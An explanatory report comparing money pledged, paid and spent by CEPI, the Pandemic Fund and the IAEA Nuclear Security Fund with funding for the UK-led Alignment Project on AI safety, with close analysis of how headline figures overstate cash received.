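# Multilateral spending on catastrophic risk compared with international money for AI safety

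## What is being compared, and what do the money words mean?

Multilateral funds for catastrophic risk pool money from several governments to protect against very large disasters, such as pandemics or nuclear terrorism. Since 2025 a few governments have also jointly funded research on AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. The AI sums are much smaller, but how much smaller depends on whether one counts the money donors have promised, the money they have paid, the money the fund has granted or the money that has been spent. In June 2025, promises and signed contributions to the Pandemic Fund came to $2.67bn, while the fund had sent out $286m in cash, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025). Comparing the first figure with a given sum for AI safety therefore produces a ratio more than nine times larger than comparing the second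 figure with the same sum.

### Three older funds and one new programme

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) began in 2017 and pays companies and research institutes to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases. Its backers include more than 30 national governments, the European Commission and several philanthropies, chiefly the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust. According to CEPI, the core investors form a council that elects representatives to the board.

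The Pandemic Fund makes grants that help low- and middle-income countries prepare for outbreaks. The World Bank's executive directors approved it on 30 June 2022 (Pandemic Fund, 2023), and it formally opened at the G20 summit in Bali that November. It is a financial intermediary fund, which means the World Bank holds the money as trustee while a separate board decides how to use it. According to the Pandemic Fund, contributing governments and countries eligible for grants have equal representation on that board. The World Bank also houses the secretariat and runs some of the projects, so money described as "going to the World Bank" can be a donor's payment, secretariat costs or a grant.

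The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set up its Nuclear Security Fund in 2002 to collect voluntary contributions, according to the IAEA's *Resource Mobilization and the Nuclear Security Fund*. The money supports training, guidance, expert missions and equipment for states that ask for help protecting nuclear and other radioactive material. The agency's Division of Nuclear Security runs the programme. The IAEA's regular budget, to which all member states must contribute, also funds this work. The European Union mentioned both sources of money in *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026), from its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

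The AI side of the comparison is the Alignment Project, which makes grants for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, leads the project. It started in July 2025 and later named its first 60 grantees, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Public bodies in Canada and Australia support the project, as do companies and foundations.

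### From promise to spending

A donor government usually starts with a pledge, a public promise of money that is not yet in a signed agreement. It then signs a contribution agreement, which binds it to pay a stated amount on stated terms. Payment may follow in instalments over several years, and only money that has reached the fund is a paid-in contribution. The World Bank uses nearly the same terms, but it also counts a promissory note, a document promising payment on demand, as paid in. Donors make most pledges in fundraising rounds, and a round that raises money for a fund's next period is called a replenishment.

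An award is a decision by the fund's board to give a stated amount to a project, made before any money moves. Boards also approve fees and running costs, so a total for "funding approved" can be larger than the total for projects. A transfer is the cash that the trustee then sends to the organisation that will run the project. In the Pandemic Fund, this might be the World Health Organization, UNICEF or a development bank, and each must sign a financial agreement with the trustee before it can submit a proposal, according to the fund's operations manual (Pandemic Fund, 2023). The World Bank's responsibility as trustee ends with the transfer, and its financial report has no figure for what the projects then did with the money.

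The last two steps are disbursement and expenditure. A disbursement is cash paid to the project or grantee, for example by UNICEF to a health ministry. Expenditure is money spent on activities, goods or staff in a given period, as recorded in the accounts. If a ministry has received $5m and spent $1m of it on laboratory equipment, the disbursement is $5m and the expenditure is $1m.

Few funds use every step. The IAEA, for example, holds and spends its donors' money itself, without an outside trustee. Each year it sets a budget allotment, which is the amount it authorises for spending from the Nuclear Security Fund. The allotment is neither income nor expenditure. In 2024 the IAEA spent €33m, more than its €28m allotment, drawing partly on contributions from earlier years.

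Suppose one state is the only donor to a new fund. It pledges $100m, signs an agreement for $80m and has so far paid $50m. The board has awarded $40m to projects, the trustee has transferred $25m to the organisation that runs them, and the projects have spent $10m. That organisation does the work itself, so there is no separate disbursement. All six sentences in the table are then true on the same day.

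| Step | Invented amount | A true sentence about "funding" |
|---|---:|---|
| Pledge | $100m | The state has announced $100m in funding. |
| Contribution agreement | $80m | The state has signed for $80m in funding. |
| Paid-in contribution | $50m | The fund has received $50m in funding. |
| Award | $40m | Projects have won $40m in funding. |
| Transfer | $25m | The trustee has sent out $25m in funding. |
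| Expenditure | $10m | Projects have used $10m in funding. |

The largest figure is ten times the smallest, although nobody has broken a promise or lost any money. Of the $90m difference, the state has not signed for $20m and has signed for but not paid $30m. The board has yet to award $10m of the cash in hand, another $15m has been awarded but not transferred, and the organisation running the projects still holds the last $15m. Adding the six amounts together would count most of the dollars more than once. The World Bank avoids one such double count by removing money from pledges once the donor signs. Its accounts would show $20m in pledges and $80m in contributions for this state.

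A fund earns income on cash it has not yet sent out, and by June 2025 the Pandemic Fund had earned $169m this way, on top of what donors had paid. Many donors promise money in their own currency. The World Bank records the paid part as the dollars it actually received and values the unpaid part at the exchange rate on the day of the report. The dollar value of an unpaid promise can therefore rise or fall while the amount promised in the donor's currency stays the same.

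Announcements about AI safety money use these words more loosely. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February 2026, the UK government described roughly £27m both as "now available" and as money that "will now be made available". On a later page, *The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that the project's first round had "awarded" over £27m. An award is a definite step, but "available" could mean a pledge, a signed agreement or cash in a bank account.

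### Money with conditions, gifts of goods and other people's money

Earmarked money is money that the donor has restricted to a named activity, place or purpose. For example, the Government of Canada's public register, *Grants and Contributions*, lists a contribution to the Nuclear Security Fund for a project on the security of small modular reactors, radioactive material in transport and nuclear facilities exposed to cyberattack. Under those terms, the IAEA could not simply move the money to, say, radiation sources in hospitals. A fund can therefore hold a large balance and still lack money for particular tasks. In January 2025, the IAEA had a list of projects it could not fund from existing contributions because of donors' conditions.

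A contribution in kind is goods, services, staff time, premises or computing given instead of cash. The IAEA's *Contributions* defines it in much the same way, as a donation of goods or services other than a financial contribution. Private donors, for instance, have promised specialised equipment for the agency's nuclear security training centre. The obvious counterpart in AI research is computing time, which the Alignment Project can offer its grantees along with their grants. Such gifts may be very valuable to recipients, but they have no cash amount until somebody prices them.

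Co-financing here means money that others put into the same projects and that never passes through the fund. The Pandemic Fund (2026) reports $1.4bn in grants awarded, $4.0bn in "co-investment" from countries and $6.1bn in "co-financing" from international partners, and describes the $11.5bn total as money "mobilized". Both of the larger amounts are co-financing as defined here. Counting them as the fund's own money would make the fund look about eight times as large as its awards. The fund's earlier progress report, for 2023–2024, used "mobilizing" only for the additional $6bn that came on top of $885m in grants. Neither the $11.5bn nor the $6bn separates money that the grants attracted from money that governments and banks would have spent anyway.

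### Totals since founding and yearly flows

A total since founding covers every year of a fund's life, while a yearly flow covers one year. If two funds each receive $30m a year, but one is 20 years old and the other has just finished its first year, their totals are $600m and $30m. The first total is 20 times the second only because the first fund is 20 times as old. It is easy to mistake a difference in age for a difference in yearly income when comparing a nuclear fund that dates from 2002 with an AI programme that dates from 2025.

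Promises that cover several years cause the same problem. The European Union's €73.7m for CEPI covers 2026 and 2027, or about €37m a year. Comparing the full amount with another donor's yearly payment makes the EU's annual contribution look twice as large as it is.

Published ratios may also mix the two kinds of figure. A Pandemic Fund factsheet (2026) puts the fund's operating costs at "only 0.45% of cumulative contributions", without stating in that passage which years the costs cover. As a rough check, the World Bank's accounts show that by June 2025 the trustee had transferred $26.2m for administration since the fund began, including $11.4m in the last twelve months. The total equals 1.0% of all pledges and contributions at that date, or 1.5% of the cash received. The last twelve months' transfers equal 0.4% and 0.7% of the same amounts. The published 0.45% therefore looks like one year's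 costs divided by several years' contributions, though the factsheet is a year newer than the accounts and may define operating costs differently. If so, the percentage will fall as contributions accumulate, even if annual operating costs stay the same.

Figures for a single year can also mislead, because they vary widely. The IAEA's allotment for nuclear security was €94m in 2020 and €23m in 2021. An average over several years is safer for the older funds. The Alignment Project is too new to have one, and its first round of grants may not reflect what it pays in a typical year.

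### What enters the comparison

Three tests decide which money belongs in the comparison.

**Is the money pooled?** Money counts as pooled only if two or more donors put it into one joint undertaking. CEPI's funding clearly counts, since its investors pay into what CEPI calls a "funding pool". A government's spending on its own laboratories to study the same diseases does not count. Earmarked contributions to a common fund count, but in a weaker sense, because the donor has already partly decided how they will be used.

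Four grants in the UK-led Alignment Project are harder to classify. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that they come from a Canadian programme at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and all go to researchers in Canada. If pooling requires only a joint programme, these grants count. If it requires a common account from which a common board can pay anyone, they look more like national spending that Canada has coordinated with its partners. The AI total therefore needs to be shown both with and without them.

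State money here means money from national governments, their agencies and the European Union, whose budget is public. Money from companies and foundations is private. The distinction matters most for the Alignment Project, whose backers include governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropy, according to the UK AI Security Institute; OpenAI alone accounts for £5.6m. The older funds have private donors too, so a fair comparison removes private money from both sides or from neither. The Gates Foundation has paid into both CEPI and the Pandemic Fund, and 16 non-governmental donors gave to the Nuclear Security Fund in 2024.

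**Is it for the stated risk?** Money is classified by the purpose donors gave it for, even if the work turns out to have other uses. State-pooled AI safety money means money that two or more governments put into one joint undertaking whose stated purpose is to make AI systems safe. This excludes joint spending on faster computers or on AI for hospitals. It also excludes a research project on the computer security of AI applications in nuclear technology, listed in the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025). The project is partly about AI, but it belongs to a programme against nuclear theft and sabotage, so any money for it counts on the nuclear side of the comparison.

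## How much has CEPI received, and how much has it spent?

CEPI's investor table records a total of $4,327.7m from investors as of 29 April 2026. Public investors, mainly national governments and the European Union, account for $3,741.4m (86%), and philanthropies and other private donors account for the remaining $586.3m. CEPI's spending is harder to establish, but its statements about unspent money suggest a total of a little over $3bn by the end of 2026.

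CEPI sorts its income by the five-year strategy the money is meant for. Donors have given or promised $2,112.3m for 2017–2021 (CEPI 1.0), $2,107.2m for 2022–2026 (CEPI 2.0) and $108.1m for 2027–2031 (CEPI 3.0).

### Contributions and pledges in CEPI's tables

CEPI has listed "contributions" and "pledges" in separate columns, and money moves from pledges to contributions as a donor's promise becomes firmer. CEPI's *Investors Overview* (2024) lists Canadian contributions, as of 20 December 2023, of $88.79m for the first period and $14.90m for the second, plus a pledge of $58.86m. Canada's total is therefore $103.69m without the pledge and $162.55m with it.

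Even the contributions CEPI lists may not all be cash it has received. Japan promised $300m in early 2022 for a strategy running to the end of 2026, and by December 2023 CEPI listed the full amount as a contribution. Australia's promise of about $74m also appears in full. Either these governments paid for five years of work within two years, or CEPI records the full value of a signed agreement before all the instalments arrive. The second seems more likely. Either way, the contributions column is an upper limit on the cash that donors have paid.

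According to its notes to the table, CEPI converts a pledge made in another currency at the exchange rate on the day of the pledge, and keeps that rate. The UK's 2022 pledge of £160m was worth $211m when the government made it. If the UK had paid the whole sum when a pound bought $1.20, CEPI would have received the equivalent of $192m but would still count the pledge as $211m. The World Bank does not fix the rate in this way, so identical pledges to CEPI and to the Pandemic Fund could have different dollar values.

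Some money also reaches CEPI early through the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), which sells bonds backed by governments' long-term promises to pay. If a government promises $10m a year for ten years, for example, IFFIm could raise about $85m immediately by selling bonds at 3% interest, and pass it on for vaccine work. The government's payments, $100m in all, would then go towards repaying the bondholders. A yearly record of what the programme received would show one large payment followed by nothing, even though the government paid the same amount every year, so a large early figure from such a donor is a poor guide to what it will give next.

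CEPI has also moved a pledge that Spain made in 2020 from the 2017–2021 period to the 2022–2026 period. This lowers income for the first period and raises it for the second in newer editions of the table, but leaves the grand total unchanged.

### COVID money and core money

About $1,729m of the $4,327.7m, or 40%, belongs to CEPI's portfolio of COVID vaccines. The other $2.6bn or so belongs to its core portfolio, which includes vaccines against diseases such as chikungunya, Rift Valley fever and Ebola, as well as technologies for quickly making vaccines against previously unknown viruses.

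Donors gave the COVID money after the pandemic had started, when the danger was obvious and their own populations were waiting for vaccines. The core money is a better measure of what they will pay before a disaster. The $4.3bn total includes the COVID money, so using it as the amount given to CEPI to prepare for epidemics overstates that amount by about two-thirds, and inflates any ratio of CEPI's money to AI safety money by the same proportion.

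Part of the COVID money arguably belongs in the core figure, because work on one pandemic vaccine can leave behind factories, trial networks and manufacturing methods that help with the next. CEPI counts among its main achievements its co-leadership of COVAX, the international scheme that delivered nearly two billion COVID vaccine doses. It also rolled $236m over from its COVID work into its 2022–2026 strategy, according to *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment*, a report by Devex, a news organisation that covers international aid. If the $1,729m still includes that $236m, the core figure should be about $2.8bn, a modest correction that leaves the COVID share at about a third.

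The split also means the governments' share of core money can only be given as a range. Public investors provided between about $2.0bn, if all $586.3m of private money went to the core portfolio, and the full $2.6bn, if all the private money went to COVID vaccines. Both figures are far below the $3.7bn that public investors have given or promised in total.

### The 2022 replenishment

CEPI sought $3.5bn for 2022–2026. At the Global Pandemic Preparedness Summit in March 2022, donors pledged $1.535bn, according to a CEPI press release that the French medical research institute Inserm reposted. That was 44% of the target.

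Even the $1.535bn included $236m rolled over from COVID work. The individual amounts Devex listed add up to the headline figure only with that money included. Without it, donors had promised about $1.3bn. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome together pledged $300m of this, and governments pledged almost all the rest, just under $1bn. The largest government pledges came from Japan ($300m), the UK ($211m), the United States ($150m) and Norway ($111m).

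The April 2026 table shows that CEPI had raised $2,107.2m for the period, which is 60% of the target and $572m more than the summit figure. The increase in new money since the summit would be larger, about $800m, if CEPI counts the rolled-over $236m in the period when donors first gave it.

The sources of some of the increase were already visible by December 2023. The table below compares the pledges Devex reported with the contributions CEPI had recorded for the same period 21 months later.

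| Government | Pledged by March 2022 | Contributions for 2022–2026 recorded by December 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Japan | $300m | $300.0m |
| Germany | $87m | $330.1m |
| Australia | $74m | $73.7m |
| Italy | $22m | $28.0m |
| Finland | $7m | $6.6m |
| Austria | $5m | $5.3m |
| Indonesia | $5m | $5.0m |
| Canada | none listed | $14.9m, plus $58.9m pledged |

Most of these governments signed for almost exactly what they had promised. Germany, the exception, signed for $243m more than it pledged at the summit. A later top-up could explain that increase, as could a decision to move German money given for COVID vaccines into the new strategy. Germany's increase and Canada's late contribution make up more than half of the $572m rise, so the rise is weak evidence that donors in general gave more than they had promised.

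Belgium, Denmark, Greece, Hungary and Iceland contributed to CEPI in the first period, but by December 2023 they had neither contributed nor pledged anything for the second. The five had given only $12m between them, so their absence made little difference to CEPI's funding. Losing Germany or Japan would matter far more, because their contributions for the two periods came to $697m and $521m respectively.

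The 2022 round shows why a replenishment should not be judged by its first day. CEPI wanted $3.5bn and appeared to have less than half of that at the summit. Four years later it had three-fifths, still far short of the target.

### How $1.1bn and $108m can both be right

CEPI launched its $3.6bn strategy for 2027–2031 on 13 February 2026. It described $1.1bn of that as "already secured and committed", leaving $2.5bn to raise. But the table it published for 29 April lists only $108.1m for 2027–2031, about a tenth of the amount it had called secured.

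Most of the difference appears to be money that CEPI already had or expected from earlier rounds. Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks* describes the $1.1bn as carried over from previous funding by philanthropic backers such as the Gates Foundation and Wellcome. The investor table sorts money by the period for which the donor gave it, so a dollar given for 2022–2026 stays in that column even if CEPI spends it in 2028. In a budget for 2027–2031, the same dollar counts as money in hand.

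The $108.1m consists of early commitments for the new period. If CEPI included all of it in the $1.1bn, the carried-over part is about $992m. If CEPI left it out, perhaps because the commitments came after February, the carried-over part could be the full $1.1bn.

However, philanthropic money cannot explain the full $1.1bn. All the private donors in CEPI's table account for $586.3m over the three periods, and CEPI must have spent some of that by now. Even if it had spent none, more than $500m would have to come from elsewhere, most likely from governments' unspent contributions. CEPI may also have counted interest on its cash, or philanthropic promises not yet in the table. Devex's description could lead a reader to treat the full $1.1bn as private money and leave it out of a comparison of state funding.

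CEPI's $1.1bn is a reasonable figure for deciding how much more it needs to raise, but a poor measure of new support for the strategy. Adding it to the $4.3bn total would also count most of it twice.

### Promises for 2027–2031 since April 2026

Five donors announced support at two events later in 2026. The European Union and Singapore were first, on 19 May, at a CEPI event during the World Health Assembly. Only the 2027 half of the EU's €73.7m falls in the new period, and CEPI says the commitment maintains the EU's current annual funding. The sum is also a maximum, since WAM, the Emirati state news agency, reported in *European Commission commits €74 million for international coalition to strengthen global health* (2026) that the Commission committed "up to" that amount from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Singapore promised $12m over four years, which its Ministry of Health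 confirmed in *Singapore renews contribution to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations* (2026). CEPI gives those years as 2027 to 2030, so the pledge averages $3m a year and doesn't cover the last year of the strategy.

Norway, the UK and Ethiopia followed on 21 September, at an event alongside the UN General Assembly. CEPI (2026) put their combined pledge at $240m, made up of $106m from Norway and up to $134m from the UK. Ethiopia promised to continue its support, but the total includes no amount for it. Its contribution is unlikely to be large, since it gave $0.30m in each of the first two periods.

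The UK figure is a maximum, and it may overlap with $26.8m from the UK that was already in the April table. The UK promised up to £100m for this strategy, at least 37.5% less than the £160m it promised for the previous one. Norway's pledge is close to its last one in dollars, at $106m compared with $111m.

The table below gives the part of each promise that falls in 2027–2031. The EU figure is half of its commitment, converted at $1.10 to $1.20 per euro. The lower UK figure excludes the possible overlap.

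| Donor | Announced in 2026 | Amount for 2027–2031 |
|---|---|---:|
| European Union | May | $41m to $44m |
| Singapore | May | $12m |
| Norway | September | $106m |
| United Kingdom | September | $107m to $134m |
| Ethiopia | September | no amount stated |
| Total | | $266m to $296m |

Including the $108.1m from the April table, the total for the new period is between $374m and $404m. It is unclear whether that $108.1m counts towards the $2.5bn CEPI is trying to raise or the $1.1bn it had already set aside. Depending on which, CEPI had raised between 11% and 16% of the $2.5bn by 21 September.

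Excluding carried-over money from both the sums raised and the targets, CEPI had raised about 40% of its target by the 2022 summit, compared with 11% to 16% in September 2026. CEPI could truthfully give a much more encouraging figure for 2026 by adding the new promises to the $1.1bn carried over. That gives $1.4bn to $1.5bn, or about 40% of the $3.6bn plan, which is close to the 44% of March 2022, a figure that also included carried-over money.

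Timing explains part of that difference. The 2022 summit took place two months into its five-year period, while the September 2026 pledges came more than three months before the next period starts. The 2022 figure also includes $300m of new money from Gates and Wellcome, whose support for the next strategy may already be counted in the $1.1bn. The comparison still suggests a slower start, particularly given the UK's reduction, but a lot of money can still arrive later, as it did in the 2022 round.

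### What CEPI has spent

The investor table records only money coming in, so spending has to be estimated by subtracting the money CEPI carries over. Donors have given or promised $4,219.5m for the first two periods, which end in December 2026. If CEPI carries between $992m and $1.1bn of that into 2027, it will have spent between $3.1bn and $3.2bn in its first ten years, or about $310m to $320m a year.

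This estimate is based on fundraising figures, and audited accounts would be more reliable. Interest earned on CEPI's cash would raise the true figure, because CEPI can spend that too. The figure would also be higher if part of the $1.1bn came from new philanthropic promises, since less of the older money would then be left. It would be lower if CEPI left out of the $1.1bn any instalments that donors have signed for but not yet paid. The estimate also covers only money leaving CEPI, and the vaccine developers it pays may not yet have spent all of it.

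COVID spending raises the yearly average. If CEPI has spent all of its COVID money on COVID vaccines, $1.4bn to $1.5bn of the total went on core work. If the $236m it rolled over in 2022 was part of that COVID money and paid for other work instead, the core figure rises to $1.6bn to $1.7bn. Core spending therefore averages roughly $140m to $170m a year over the decade, about half the overall average.

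The carried-over money is not evidence that CEPI cannot use what donors give it. Vaccine development takes years, and some of the more than 50 vaccine candidates CEPI has backed will need payments after 2026 under contracts it has already signed. "Committed" in "secured and committed" could equally refer to these contracts or to the donors' commitment to pay. If it refers to the contracts, part of the $1.1bn is already allocated and CEPI has less available for new projects than the sum suggests.

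Under the new strategy, CEPI would spend $3.6bn over five years, or $720m a year. That is more than twice its estimated average so far and at least four times its average for core work. The $1.4bn to $1.5bn in carried-over money and new promises would cover between $270m and $300m a year, slightly less than CEPI has been spending.

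## How much of the Pandemic Fund's money has reached projects?

By 30 June 2025, the Pandemic Fund's trustee had transferred $225.2m for projects, according to the World Bank's accounts. That was 27% of the $826.0m the board had awarded for projects, 13% of the $1,731.9m donors had paid in, and 8% of the total they had pledged or signed for. The projects had spent less than the amount transferred. A year earlier, the trustee had transferred $85.8m and projects had spent about $14.6m.

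### How a grant travels

A country or group of countries applies for a grant together with one or more of the 14 implementing entities, which are organisations the fund has accredited to run projects. A technical panel reviews the proposals and the board chooses which to fund. The trustee sends the money to the implementing entities when they request it, usually in instalments. In the second round, grants were capped at $25m for a single country and $40m for a group of countries. An entity could normally take up to 7% of a grant as its fee.

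The fund's headline awards include those fees. The first two rounds came to $885m, of which $826.0m was for projects and $59.4m for fees, according to the accounts. The World Health Organization is responsible for almost half of the project money ($396.8m), followed by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization ($163.3m) and the World Bank's lending arm ($147.5m).

The Pandemic Fund awarded about $50m to Ethiopia's project, one of its largest, in July 2023. Three UN agencies run the project with the country's ministries of health, agriculture and finance. The agencies reported that by 30 June 2024 they had received $39.9m and spent $4.5m on the project's activities and $2.5m on administration, according to the Fund's *Building a Pandemic-Resilient World* (2024).

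### What the trustee has received and sent out

The table shows the trustee's accounts for the whole fund. All amounts are totals since the fund began.

| Step | 30 June 2024 | 30 June 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pledged by donors but not signed | $250.0m | $417.0m |
| Signed contribution agreements | $1,687.6m | $2,255.0m |
| Paid in by donors | $1,283.9m | $1,731.9m |
| Investment income | $91.3m | $168.7m |
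| Approved by the board, including fees and running costs | $365.4m | $925.4m |
| Transferred by the trustee | $111.3m | $285.5m |
| Part of those transfers meant for projects | $85.8m | $225.2m |
| Still held by the trustee | $1,264.0m | $1,615.1m |

Donors had paid in $1,283.9m by June 2024, which can be checked against the fund's other figures. The trustee held $1,264.0m and had already transferred $111.3m, a total of $1,375.2m, of which $91.3m was investment income. Counting the full total as donors' money would overstate their payments by 7%.

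At that date the fund had earned more by investing its cash than it had sent to projects, mainly because donors paid early. They had put in $1,120.7m by 30 June 2023, nearly three weeks before the board made its first awards, according to the World Bank accounts for the following year. The first transfer to a project did not come until 31 January 2024, largely because the implementing entities had six months to get approval from their own governing bodies. The trustee was quicker, making each of its first eight transfers within ten days of a request, and five of them within four.

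The balance kept growing after the projects had started. In the year to June 2025 the trustee took in $525.4m, including investment income, and sent out $174.3m. Some of the cash was for projects that draw their grants over several years, which is normal. The board had awarded or approved $639.9m of the $1,615.1m, but the other $975.2m had no recipient yet. The Pandemic Fund's minutes of a 2025 board meeting list almost the same amount, $977.5m, as available for new funding rounds.

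The board has since used about half of the June 2025 balance. It announced a third round of awards on 12 February 2026, bringing the total to $1.4bn. The earlier rounds accounted for $885m, which leaves roughly $500m for the third. The fund also planned to open a fourth call for proposals on 1 April 2026, so the balance should not be taken as a sign that it was unable to place the money. Contributions are a poor guide to the fund's activity in a given year. In the year to June 2025, donors paid in $448.0m and the trustee transferred $139.4m for projects.

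Almost all of the money comes from governments. The Gates Foundation, the Rockefeller Foundation and Wellcome had paid $35.9m between them by June 2025, about 2% of donors' payments. Excluding them leaves $1,696.0m of state money, so whether private donors are counted matters much less here than for CEPI.

### What the projects have spent

The trustee's accounts track money only until it is transferred to the implementing entities, but those entities also report their spending to the fund. Their returns for the 19 first-round projects, which appear in the Pandemic Fund report, add up to $14.6m spent on project activities by 30 June 2024, or 4% of the $338m awarded to those projects. The entities had spent another $4.0m on administration and $0.1m on monitoring.

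Most projects had barely begun. The majority started between February and July 2024. Ethiopia, Burkina Faso, Togo and Yemen accounted for 84% of the spending on activities. Five projects had spent nothing on activities, and three of those had not yet received any money.

These figures are rougher than the trustee's. The entities reported receiving $122.8m, while the trustee recorded sending them $96.4m, including fees. Some entities may have included money they had requested but did not receive until after the end of June. The trustee's figure is probably more accurate because it comes from the accounts of the body that made the payments. The table of returns also has at least one error. It lists Togo's spending as 4.93% of the money received, but the dollar amounts in the same row work out at 26%. The column heading for spending is "spent", but a footnote uses "disbursement" for the same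 money, so the $14.6m may include cash that an agency had passed to a ministry but the ministry had not yet used.

Spending has almost certainly risen a great deal since then. The Pandemic Fund's *2nd Progress Report Executive Summary* (2026) reports that by mid-2025 the supported projects had trained almost 90,000 community health workers and set up or upgraded 353 laboratory facilities. It does not give the cost of this work, and other organisations may have paid for part of it. Spending from the fund's grants by June 2025 can safely be put only between $14.6m and the $225.2m transferred, though it was probably well inside both limits.

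### Two billion, three billion

The fund has published several fundraising totals, but none of them measures the cash it has received. In its July 2024 appeal for new money, it cited "seed funding of US$2 billion from 27 contributors" (Pandemic Fund (2024)). The trustee's accounts for the previous month also list 27 contributors, whose pledges and signed agreements came to $1,937.6m. They had paid $1,283.9m, about two-thirds of that amount. The fund made a stronger claim on its website, where it said it had "raised" $2bn in seed capital, while the chairs of its board wrote more accurately of its "first US$2 billion in pledges".

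The home page has used another figure, "over US$2.1 billion" committed. That figure appears to date from between June 2024 and June 2025 and not to have been updated. The page names Portugal as a donor, but Portugal was not in the trustee's table in June 2024. By June 2025, the total was $2,255.0m in signed agreements, or $2,672.0m with pledges.

The July 2024 appeal sought a second $2bn. Pledges towards it are usually put at $982m, or 49% of the target. That includes up to $667m from the United States, leaving $315m from everyone else. The other donors largely followed through on their pledges. By June 2025 they had signed for just under $300m more than a year earlier, with the largest increases coming from Italy, Germany and Japan. But part of the American money was not new, so the appeal added less than $982m.

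The Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026), published in March, reported that 28 countries and philanthropies had "committed" "nearly US$3 billion". A factsheet from June 2026 describes the same sum as "pledged" (Pandemic Fund). The fund may have reached this total by adding the $982m to the original $2bn, which would count $250m of American money twice. Adding $982m to the exact June 2024 figure of $1,937.6m and subtracting the repeated $250m gives $2,669.6m, within $3m of the trustee's total for June 2025. The match is partly luck, because exchange rates moved during the year, but it suggests that the accounts and the headline figure describe mostly the same promises. New pledges since June 2025 could also have closed some of the gap between the trustee's total and the headline figure.

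The Pandemic Fund had received $1.73bn in cash from donors by June 2025. A year later, its own count of pledges was still below $3bn. Descriptions of the fund as having received more than $3bn are therefore far too high.

### What became of the American pledge

On 24 July 2024, the day the fund launched its appeal, the US Treasury announced a "planned contribution" of up to $667m (*United States Announces Up to $667 Million Planned Contribution*, 2024). That is one-third of the $2bn target, which suggests that the US set the amount as a share of what the fund hoped to raise.

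According to the trustee's accounts, the United States had signed for and paid $450m by June 2024, before the announcement, and had pledged another $250m. A year later its total pledge was $1,117m, which is $450m plus $667m. The $667m must therefore have included the $250m already pledged, so only $417m was new.

By June 2025 the United States had signed for and paid the $250m, bringing its payments to $700m. It had not signed for the remaining $417m, which was the trustee's entire balance of unsigned pledges. The United States had therefore paid 37% of the announced sum, all of it money it had promised before the announcement.

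The fund's 2026 headline total of nearly $3bn very probably still includes the $417m, although the words "up to" and "planned" allowed Washington to give less. Without that money, pledges stood at $2.25bn in June 2025, and the same 28 contributors would have had to add at least $600m within nine months to reach the 2026 total.

The fund depends heavily on the United States, which has supplied 40% of all the cash paid in, and 56% of the cash paid in during the year to June 2025. If the United States never signs for the $417m, the fund's pledges and contributions would fall by 16%, but the trustee already holds more than enough cash to pay the existing grants.

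### What is in the $11.5bn

The fund's own awards make up 12% of its $11.5bn "portfolio". Co-investment by recipient countries makes up 35%, and co-financing from international partners 53%. The fund divides this outside money by its own awards to get what it calls a leverage ratio of more than seven to one.

The outside amounts began as estimates of what applicants and implementing entities expected to contribute, in cash and in kind, when they proposed their projects. Because in-kind contributions counted, a ministry could include staff it already employed and laboratories it already owned. The table gives the estimates for each round. The third-round figures are approximate because they come from subtracting the earlier rounds from rounded totals.

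| Round | Awards | Co-financing | Countries' co-investment | Outside money per $1 awarded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | $338m | $1,851m | $312m | $6.40 |
| 2024 | $547m | $1,831m | $2,146m | $7.30 |
| 2026 | about $0.5bn | about $2.4bn | about $1.5bn | $7 to $9 |
| Total | $1.4bn | $6.1bn | $4.0bn | $7.20 |

Three projects account for most of the outside money reported in the 2024 round. Tunisia won $25.0m and listed $870.9m of its own money as co-investment. The Philippines won $24.9m and listed $889.2m in co-financing and $111.8m in co-investment. A project covering several countries in South and South-East Asia won $15.5m and listed $871.9m in co-financing and co-investment combined. Together, the three received 12% of the grant money and reported 70% of the outside money. The ratio of outside money to grant money is 7.3 for the whole round and 2.5 for the other 25 projects.

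Some projects brought in less outside money than they received in grants. Ghana listed $7.9m in outside money alongside a $16.3m grant, and the Democratic Republic of Congo listed $7.2m alongside $25.0m. The average of seven to one is therefore a poor guide to what a typical grant attracts. It is also a poor forecast of the next round's ratio, which will depend on whether another country submits a very large health budget or loan.

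By mid-2025, partners had disbursed 45% of the co-financing for the first two rounds, or about $1.66bn based on the estimates above, and countries had disbursed 21.5% of their co-investment, or about $0.53bn. The percentages come from *Strengthening Our Defenses Against Global Health Threats* (2026) by Priya Basu, the fund's executive head. The trustee had transferred $259m of the $885m in grants, or 29%, including fees.

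| Part of the first two rounds | Promised or awarded | Share moved by mid-2025 | Amount moved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grants | $885m | 29% | $0.26bn |
| Co-financing | $3,682m | 45% | $1.66bn |
| Countries' co-investment | $2,458m | 21.5% | $0.53bn |
| Total | $7,025m | 35% | $2.44bn |

In the table, the percentages for outside money count cash disbursed to projects, but the grants row counts cash sent to implementing entities, which may still have been holding it. The fund's own share of the money that had reached projects was therefore smaller than it appears in the table. The $2.44bn is about a fifth of the $11.5bn that the fund now cites because the third-round projects had no awards at the time.

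### How much would have been spent anyway?

There is only weak evidence that the fund caused the outside money to appear, which is what "unlocked" and "mobilized" imply. Basu writes that the co-financing comes largely from multilateral development banks, which lend to governments for health, roads, schools and other purposes. According to the World Bank's *Establishment of a Financial Intermediary Fund for Pandemic Prevention Preparedness and Response*, these banks were already the largest external source of money for pandemic preparedness in developing countries when the fund was still a proposal. The World Bank was the largest lender among them and had made ambitious commitments to do more. Some of the loans now in the $11.5bn would very likely have gone ahead without a grant.

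The speed of the payments is also some evidence that many of the loans belonged to programmes that were already running. By mid-2025, co-financiers had paid out a larger share of their money than the trustee had of the fund's. If the grants had led to the loans, the loans would probably have followed the grants. Basu presents the 45% as a sign of strong early momentum. Development banks may also simply move faster once a project has approval, so the timing is only suggestive.

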